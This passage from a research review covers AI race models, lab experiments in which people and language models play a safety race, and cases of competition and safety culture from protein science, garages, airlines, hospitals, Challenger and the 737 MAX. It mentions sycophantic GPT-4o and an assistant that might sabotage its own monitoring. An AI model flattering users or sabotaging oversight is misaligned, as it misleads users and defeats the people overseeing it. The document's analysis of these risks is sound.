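
- Above 78%, developers become safe without any rules.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps.
- Below 33%, they do better on average by being unsafe, and regulation lowers their welfare.

With more than two developers in a race, the middle range grows, because one reckless developer can beat all the careful ones. The copycat strategy, which encourages cooperation in many repeated games, doesn't move the boundaries here, because a developer is already behind by the time it copies its rival's recklessness.

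If the finish is far away, steady sales matter more than the final prize. A developer caught being unsafe loses its users for that round, and safe behaviour becomes normal. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which developers are too careful and less monitoring would raise welfare.

But "welfare" here is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone outside the race. In the basic version, a setback hurts only the reckless developer, and in an extension it also hurts the others in the race. By this measure, regulation is harmful when the chance of disaster is 30%. That conclusion may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but it doesn't tell governments what to do about a disaster that would kill people outside the race.

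### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), gives the most direct model of today's industry. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and catastrophe is more likely when it arrives.

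There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose the winner gains 60 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every firm 100 whether or not it raced, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The winner can expect 30 − 50 = −20, so everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −50, while a firm that enters with an even chance of winning expects 15 − 50 = −35. Even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 60%, it would expect −48, which is still slightly better than staying out.

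According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, this may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that bound everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. This is a possible motive, but there is no evidence here that any executive actually has it.

A firm can also slow its rivals by slowing down itself, if they believe it will do so. Its restraint makes speed less urgent for them, and all the firms may end up better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the leader loses by slowing down if its rival never responds. A lab's promise of restraint should therefore help only if rivals expect the lab to keep it and would change their own plans in response.

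More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can pay for both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can improve outcomes in some conditions, as can a cautious public project that gives private firms a reason to be more careful.

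### Does safety cost speed?

All these models assume some conflict between care and progress, an assumption Brundage doubted. The conflict is partly a matter of definition. If a precaution helps a product win, a company under pressure will take it anyway, so "safety" in a race model can mean only the precautions that protect the developer or the world but don't improve performance. Customers want a coding assistant that doesn't delete their files, so competition should favour one. They are less likely to notice whether the lab spent an extra month checking if the same assistant would sabotage its own monitoring.

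The models therefore give no reason to think that competition lowers every kind of safety. Competition could improve the kinds that customers notice while reducing the others.

A small addition to the two-team model, which isn't in *Racing to the precipice*, shows how much buyers could change. Suppose that precautions attract customers, staff or investors, and that this wins back a fraction k of the ground they cost. The score becomes c − (1 − k)s. To overtake, the follower now has to go below s − L/(1 − k), so the leader's safety becomes L/[(1 − k)e], up to a maximum of 1. For a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1:

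| Share of lost ground won back (k) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 |

If k is above 1, precautions put a team ahead, so competition encourages teams to take more of them. The model's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the value of k, which was originally set to zero and which nobody has measured for frontier labs.

Buyers can reward only what they see, though, and they may misjudge it. When OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, users liked it. If k is high for visible precautions and zero for hidden ones, a lab might shift effort from hidden precautions to visible ones, which could make its models more dangerous while improving their reputation.

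### Does one winner take the whole prize?

In *Racing to the precipice*, the first team to finish gets everything. Ordinary competition for customers is milder. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model a market where the first firm to deploy gets a larger share, but the later one still gets something. They list reasons why an early lead might last, including user data, AI that helps build the next AI, and the difficulty of switching from an assistant that has learned one's habits.

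Researchers also disagree about whether a lead in very advanced AI would give one country a decisive advantage over others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite arguments that countermeasures could weaken the advantage and that spying could make it brief. They still think the mere possibility of a decisive lead could start an arms race. Competitors' beliefs about the prize determine how hard they race, and those beliefs may be wrong.

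Firms could also agree in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the *Racing to the precipice* model. The winner gives part of any enormous profit to good causes that the losers also value. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, every firm pledges half the prize, and each values donated money 80% as much as money of its own. The pledge lowers the value of winning safely from 1 to 0.9 and raises the value of losing to a safe winner from 0.5 to 0.65. This in effect reduces enmity from 0.5 to 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72.

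Bova and colleagues find that firms would gain from joining the agreement in a wide range of conditions, and most of all when the race is most dangerous. Enforcing it would be difficult. They suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, but acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Who bears the harm, and who knows the risk?

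For a lab to take care, it has to lose more from causing a disaster than from coming second. In the two-team race, a winner that causes a disaster loses everything it hoped to gain. At maximum enmity it still accepts an 80% risk of disaster, because coming second would be just as bad for it.

Another addition to the published model makes the team that causes a disaster pay a further penalty of h times the prize. A follower that overtakes then expects (s − L) − (1 − s + L)h, compared with (1 − e)s if it stays behind. The leader's safety rises to the level at which these are equal, [h + L(1 + h)]/(h + e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, a penalty equal to the prize raises safety from 0.2 to 0.7, and complete safety requires a penalty four times the prize. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to enforce the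 penalty.

Choi and colleagues study liability in more detail. In their model, firms can deploy an AI now or test it first, and can withdraw it if it turns out to be unsafe. For a single firm, they find that its interests match society's if it pays for the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. For example, a firm that keeps a quarter of the total benefit as profit should pay for a quarter of the damage.

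With two firms, that is no longer enough. The advantage of going first can lead both to deploy too early, even though they would make more money together by waiting. A firm may rush just because it expects the other to. This is more likely if the firms' systems are similar, because then they are more likely to both be safe, which is when deploying early is profitable. But Choi and colleagues also find that when a firm can learn a lot from what happens to its rival's product, each may wait and let the other take the risk. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from deploying too early to deploying too cautiously for their joint profit. At still higher risk, nobody deploys early, whether the firms compete or coordinate.

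*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future gains, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. Cooperation between labs would mainly address the competition, while liability would address the harm. A lab with no rivals and full liability could still go faster than others would like, because it cares less about the distant future than they do.

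The remaining assumption is that firms know the risk. In *Racing to the precipice* every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Real labs don't, because their tests miss faults that nobody thought to look for. This assumption can matter more than any of the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the true hazard is 1.2 but both firms believe it is 0.4, they will race, although with accurate beliefs they could have sustained restraint out of self-interest. Better evidence of danger could slow them down even if their enmity, their number and the size of the prize stayed the same.

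Disagreement among labs about the risk makes the race more dangerous. If several labs are equally capable, the one that thinks precautions are least necessary will take the fewest and, in the model, finish first. That lab then sets the level of risk for everyone, even if its optimism is mistaken.

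## Do people and firms cut corners when they compete?

Race models show when competitors would gain by cutting safety, but real people may be more careful or more reckless than the models assume. Researchers have studied this by paying volunteers to play race games, and by comparing scientists and companies that face more competition with those that face less. Nobody has run such an experiment on frontier labs, so this evidence applies to them only by analogy.

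### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Strangers played in pairs, each in the role of a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw what the other had done. The rules were:

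- A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5.
- If both played Safe, each earned 1 point. If both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average.
- Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.
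- The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers ran no such risk.

These rules reward a player for being slightly more reckless than a careful rival. Against someone who always plays Safe, the average earnings over nine rounds work out as follows:

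| Strategy | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe move wins the whole prize and adds little risk, even in the 90% group. *Racing to the precipice* describes the same temptation, since a team wins by setting its level of safety just below its rival's.

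On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups. They expected the higher risk to make people more careful, but found no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results. The groups also played months apart and had different mixes of nationalities, so the eight-point gap is weak evidence that risk deters people. A player's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe moves.

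The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's last move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Some of this may not be imitation, because the rival could have been reacting to the player's own earlier Unsafe moves. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis. They were only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance, in a version that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

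The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an Unsafe move. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse, and players who were further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they describe the results as associations.

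A larger limitation is that nobody played without a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. Unsafe moves also earned more points in every round, so some players may have chosen them for the money rather than to win. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a lab that releases a dangerous model endangers other people. The experiment does suggest that one competitor's recklessness can make another reckless, which is how a race to the bottom would begin.

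### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven commercial language models play this game in pairs. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves was:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

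The two OpenAI models are 37 points apart, so these results don't amount to a ranking of the companies that made the models. The instructions also mattered a great deal. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead in races with three to five players, it played Unsafe 6% of the time if its prompt described a company executive with little appetite for risk, and 63% of the time if the executive was risk-loving. The risk-loving description also reversed the effect of the model's position. With no description, it played Unsafe more often when it was last than when it led.

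A model can also make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. When they gave it the arithmetic for the current round, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%. Stronger models probably keep track better, but their moves alone would not prove that they do.

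People also differed far more than copies of the same model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A thousand runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a thousand people. The results would be useful to a company that planned to let one of these models make its decisions, but they are not evidence about executives, who remember previous races and have colleagues, investors and reputations to think about.

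### Scientists who fear being beaten

The closest field evidence about research comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the structure to the data. Spending more time on the crystal and the fitting usually produces a better model, but another team may publish first.

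Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that receives almost every new structure. The archive suits the question because it calculates or checks measures of each structure's quality itself, so researchers cannot inflate them. They combined three of these measures: how detailed the X-ray data is, how well the structure predicts data that the scientist set aside when fitting it, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles.

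Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already submitted a structure of a near-identical protein when the first team's came out. This catches only races that both teams nearly finished, which account for about 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories. They therefore also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often other papers would cite its structure, because important proteins should attract more rivals. They based these estimates on facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

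Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations between projects led by the same person, so careless scientists choosing famous proteins doesn't fully explain it.

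Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for their size barely changed the result, but size is only one source of difficulty. For a better test, Hill and Stein examined structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have much less reason to fear that someone else will publish first. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of important structures, the groups' work should have shown just as large a drop.

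| Change from a low-potential to a high-potential protein | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to submission | 2.5 months shorter | about 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may have felt some rivalry too.

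This is the nearest thing in the research literature to a comparison between a cooperative lab and a competitive one, and the cooperative one did better. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the genomics groups also had different funding and goals, and generally worked on smaller proteins. They were also faster, taking about seven months from data to submission while other laboratories took twenty, partly because they seldom wrote a paper. The two kinds of laboratory did about equally well on unimportant proteins, which suggests that quality suffered where a project was important enough to race for, and not simply from working fast or in an ordinary laboratory.

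However, Hill and Stein found almost no difference in quality between structures that were in a race and structures that weren't. They argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the number of actual races is a poor measure of this fear. They then used the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species to estimate the effect of competition, and found a large one. But this method works only if the structures of human proteins differ in quality only because of competition, which is hard to prove.

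Their survey of 309 structural biologists supports the explanation. They asked the biologists to imagine a project, and told a randomly chosen group that it was likely to appear in a leading journal. This group put the chance of a competitor at 72%, and the rest put it at 57%. Both figures are far above the 8% of structures that were in a measured race, even allowing for races that one team abandoned early. Competitive pressure depends on what people expect, and these scientists seem to expect a rival more often than not.

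Another question in the survey was about the scientists' own behaviour. Those who were told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told they were probably alone. Yet they planned to do only 3.4% less on a list of checks such as repeating key experiments. They may have been able to work faster without much harm, or they may have been reluctant to admit to skipping checks. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered, including immunology and social psychology.

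People can rush even when the prize is not enormous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, although winners got more attention. Labs could therefore hurry even if coming second in AI is quite profitable.

Later teams redid the poor protein structures, which closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total. Whether an AI lab can safely release a model early and repair it later depends on what the model does before the lab repairs it.

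### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so drivers have a reason to choose a lenient garage. A driver whose car passes may also come back for years of servicing. Garages cannot compete by cutting the price of the test, so leniency is one of the few things they can offer.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by a smaller amount each time. Newly opened garages, which had few loyal customers, relaxed their standards more than established ones when competition was strong. Competition had less effect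 on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

Cleaner cars in busy areas probably don't explain this pattern, because competition raised leniency most for the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. For cars built before 1996, the garage measured the exhaust itself, and a mechanic could rig the result or even test a different car. Newer cars had an onboard computer that recorded faults, which was harder to manipulate.

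Competition in this market gave customers what they wanted, as it is meant to, but it harmed everyone who breathed the air. Bennett and colleagues mention a similar case in finance, where companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market.

### Airlines short of money

Competition can also reduce safety by leaving firms with less money to spend on it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's operating profit margin with its accidents the following year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. The analysis controlled for the number and length of flights, experience, and the extra dangers of flying in Alaska. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and more incidents, which are dangerous events that do no serious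 harm. The link was strongest for smaller airlines.

Rose tested the effect of profitability, which competition may reduce but which can also fall because of a recession or bad management. She declined to draw a conclusion about deregulation, which opened US airlines to much freer competition in 1978. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reported an average of 3.8 fatal accidents a year after deregulation, down from 6.3 before. Aircraft were improving throughout the period, so the fall doesn't show that competition made flying safer, but it is evidence against the idea that opening an industry to competition must make it more dangerous. The government had deregulated fares and routes but kept its safety rules, which set a minimum that struggling airlines still had to meet.

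Rose's data also show that safety is hard to measure when accidents are rare. The average airline in the sample had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. Incidents were far more common, but a careful airline might report more of them and so look worse than a careless one.

### Where competition has helped

Software companies that use the same underlying code sometimes discover that their products share a security flaw. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compares how quickly companies issued a fix when more or fewer others had the same flaw. Companies were faster when more of their direct rivals were affected, and also when more non-competitors, which sold different kinds of product, were affected. Non-competitors probably matter because once any company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw and the other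 companies' customers are exposed. Part of the apparent benefit of competition therefore comes from disclosure.

England has tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors at negotiated prices. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that waiting times fell in areas with more competition, but deaths after heart attacks rose. Buyers could see waiting times, but hospitals' death rates were not public.

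From 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could compete on quality but not on price. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared areas with many hospitals to choose from and areas with few, before and after the change. Deaths fell more where patients had more choice, and costs did not rise. Some health researchers doubt that competition was the cause, because heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital. The usual reply is that heart-attack deaths reflect how well a hospital is run in general.

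There is also broader, less direct evidence. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety, have fewer injuries, and are more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals. Companies that misbehaved later lost ground in their markets, but only if they had strong competitors. That makes sense, because customers can leave over misconduct only if they know about it and have an alternative.

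### What separates the good cases from the bad

Fixed prices can't be the whole explanation, because they accompanied better care in English hospitals but fraud in New York garages. When firms cannot compete on price, they compete on whatever else buyers value, which differs between patients and drivers.

| Case | Can buyers see the quality that matters? | Do they want it? | Who bears most of the harm? | Result of more competition |
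|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | They see only pass or fail | No | The public | More lenient tests |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times yes, deaths no | Yes | Patients | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | More than before | Yes | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| Shared software flaws | Yes, once someone discloses the flaw | Yes | Mainly users | Faster fixes |
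| Protein structures | Specialists can | Yes, but being first counts for more | Later researchers | Poorer structures |

Competition helped when buyers wanted safety, could judge it and would suffer without it. When buyers wanted safety but couldn't see it, firms neglected it in favour of something visible. When buyers didn't want it, competition put the firms that provided it at a disadvantage. In the earlier addition to the two-team race model, k is the share of lost ground that a precaution wins back by attracting customers. It may be high for patching, but it is negative for an honest garage, because strictness takes effort and also drives customers away.

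This pattern comes from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not established, and it likely has exceptions. In a mathematical model of misconduct in finance, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that a market with many small firms does not necessarily lead to misconduct if firms respond to a new competitor by specialising, or if the people asked to commit the misconduct react to it emotionally. Because of that reaction, a firm's culture still has some influence in a fiercely competitive market, at least over harms that staff can easily picture.

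### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

Fixing faults in frontier AI that customers can see and dislike, such as a coding assistant deleting files, resembles patching software. Competition should push labs to correct these faults, although perhaps only after release.

Customers can also notice a behaviour and like it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's user tests because people enjoyed it. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering, or stricter about dangerous requests, may lose users to one that doesn't. This is closer to the case of the garages, whose customers like to pass an inspection, except that the flattered user is often harmed too.

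The effect of competition on rare catastrophic faults is harder to predict. Suppose a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Most customers would not want this, but they couldn't detect it, and most of the victims would be people who had never bought the product. Airline passengers cannot inspect an engine either, but airlines have a public accident record, insurers who study it, and a regulator that sets minimum standards. Even with that record, Rose needed thirty years of data from 35 airlines to find a link between profits and accidents. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, so customers cannot identify and reward the lab least likely to cause one.

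For this kind of fault, frontier AI resembles both the 1990s hospitals, because quality is hidden, and the garages, because the victims are outsiders. But the head of a lab has more reason to be careful than a garage owner. A garage owner loses almost nothing when a dirty car passes, while a large enough disaster would harm the head of the lab along with everyone else. That may still not be enough to make a lab careful, as the race models show.

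Evaluations could make hidden faults visible to buyers, which would make AI more like the cases where competition helped. But if a lab chooses and pays its own evaluator, much as a driver chooses a garage, evaluators competing for its business would have a reason to be lenient. In New York, competition did the least damage where test results were hardest to fake, which suggests that the test's design matters as much as the tester's honesty.

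## Does an organisation's culture change its accident record?

A well-designed test protects people only if someone acts on the result. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals that failed. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a test pilot had found that a fault in one of the aircraft's systems could be catastrophic. Investigators blamed the culture at NASA and Boeing, and documents from both cases show how that culture affected particular technical decisions.

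### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, with the second as a backup in case the first failed. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Thiokol did not accept that early tests had revealed a serious flaw in the joint, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' view that the design was unacceptable.

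The sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records to reconstruct what followed. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), she explains that engineers had expected no damage to the rings in flight. When they found some, they analysed it, decided that the second ring would provide a backup, and recommended flying again. That first decision became a precedent for accepting a little more damage each time. Vaughan calls this normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it so far.

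The warnings were less clear at the time than they are now. After engineers fixed a problem, several flights would return undamaged. In January 1985 a launch after three very cold nights caused the worst damage yet, but nobody could show that cold was responsible, and nobody expected such weather again. By the middle of that year the rings were eroding on every flight. NASA had adopted a procedure that positioned the rings properly but made erosion more likely, so engineers took the erosion as a sign that they understood the joint.

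From December 1982, NASA listed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a secondary O-ring eroded, NASA put a formal constraint on launches, which the booster project's manager then waived for six flights in a row. The officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A system for tracking anomalies might have alerted them, but the booster project never logged the erosion because it did not class it as an anomaly.

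On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, 34 people at three sites discussed the next morning's launch by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Their case was weak, because their charts also showed damage from a launch at 75°F and tests suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify his concern. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

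Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that a senior manager asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers then recommended launching, though they had no new data. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night its staff tried and failed to prove that the boosters were not.

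When NASA asked if anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. Thiokol's engineers did not know that the senior Marshall official on the call had been listing people to contact about cancelling the launch. The shuttle took off the next morning at 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

NASA's culture affected two technical decisions here. Engineers classed erosion as an acceptable risk, which let NASA keep flying without redesigning the joint or finding out how it behaved in the cold. Managers then refused to delay a launch unless it was proven dangerous, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

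Investigators disagree about why. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, and this view of the accident as a management failure has dominated discussion since, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. Vaughan says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she also expected to find misconduct, but found that managers had followed every rule for approving launches and that the engineers who objected that night had recommended flying on earlier occasions. The managers could have waited for a warmer slot that afternoon if they had believed the morning launch was unsafe.

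Vaughan blames pressure to launch, since NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself. She also blames NASA's tradition of rigorous engineering, which required numbers and excluded hunches. Insisting on evidence is usually part of a good safety culture, but here it helped managers dismiss a correct warning.

### What Boeing did to keep up with Airbus

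In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which it promised would use up to 15% less fuel than earlier aircraft. Boeing responded by putting new engines on its existing 737, which one analyst estimated would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. The new engines' larger size and different position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

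The most detailed account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after 18 months of interviews and document requests. The main steps were:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. |
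| 2012 | To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from repeat tests of the aircraft's electronics. |
| 2013 | Managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup measure of airspeed, because of its cost and because pilots might then need simulator training. |
| 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. |
| 2015 | An employee asked if the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. |
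| 2016 | Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change. |
| 2018–19 | On two flights a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. |

The critical technical decision was to let MCAS act on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. After the crashes, Boeing planned to connect it to both, stop it from activating repeatedly, and recommend simulator training, so a safer design was possible.

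The evidence of a commercial motive is strongest for the decision to play down MCAS. Minutes from 2013 record a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing also never classed MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA. A closer review would probably have caught the system's dependence on one sensor, though this is an inference.

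Several Boeing engineers raised concerns, but speaking up was not always comfortable. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory who was worried about manufacturing defects, wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. He later testified that when he said the military would stop production over such problems, a manager replied that the military doesn't have to make a profit. Pierson's concerns were not about MCAS, so his account is evidence of how Boeing treated warnings but doesn't explain the crashes.

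Competition with Airbus helps to explain Boeing's concern with cost and time, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two companies had been rivals for decades while flying became much safer. Many current and former employees told the committee that financial goals began to displace engineering ones after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. They were speaking after two crashes, which may have affected how they remembered the change.

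The regulator also failed. In a draft review after the first crash, FAA staff found that Boeing had complied with the rules when certifying the aircraft. People at NASA had also followed the procedures, but Vaughan found that they sincerely believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly, while the committee accuses Boeing of hiding what it knew. Encouraging staff to speak up would help more when managers don't know about a problem than when they already know and stay quiet.

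### Do safer workplaces have better safety surveys?

Two disasters can't show how much culture usually matters, but researchers have compared safety climate, as staff describe it in surveys, with injuries at many workplaces. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies. Safe behaviour was most closely linked to workers' knowledge and motivation, followed by safety climate. Accidents and injuries were most closely linked to the climate shared by a work group, with a correlation of about −0.39, compared with only about −0.14 for an individual worker's own view of the climate. (A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 means a perfect link in which injuries fall as the climate improves.)

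A poor safety climate might cause injuries, but injuries might also lower workers' opinion of the climate. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues therefore separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. At the level of whole organisations, climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, while injuries predicted later climate slightly better, at about −0.29. Both directions are plausible, but the first relationship is modest, with differences in climate accounting for about 6% of the variation in later injuries.

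*How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites both analyses as evidence that safety climate robustly predicts safety. The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't establish that improving the climate would prevent the same share of injuries, because a third factor, such as old machinery or a shortage of staff, could worsen both the climate and the injury rate. Beus and colleagues also found that the link looked stronger when a survey included questions about things other than climate, and that it weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Workers' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries better than any other part of safety climate.

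Most of these injuries come from falls, cuts and similar accidents, which workers see happen and can often prevent themselves. A good record on such injuries may be weak evidence that rare disasters are unlikely. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken declining injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. A low injury rate would also be weak evidence that an AI lab is safe, since hardly anyone gets hurt at the office and the danger comes from what the lab makes.

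### Why better hospital teams had more recorded errors

Counting incidents can also be misleading. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of hospital drug errors, Edmondson surveyed eight units about teamwork and leadership and compared the answers with the number of errors that medical investigators had recorded. She expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes, but they had higher recorded error rates.

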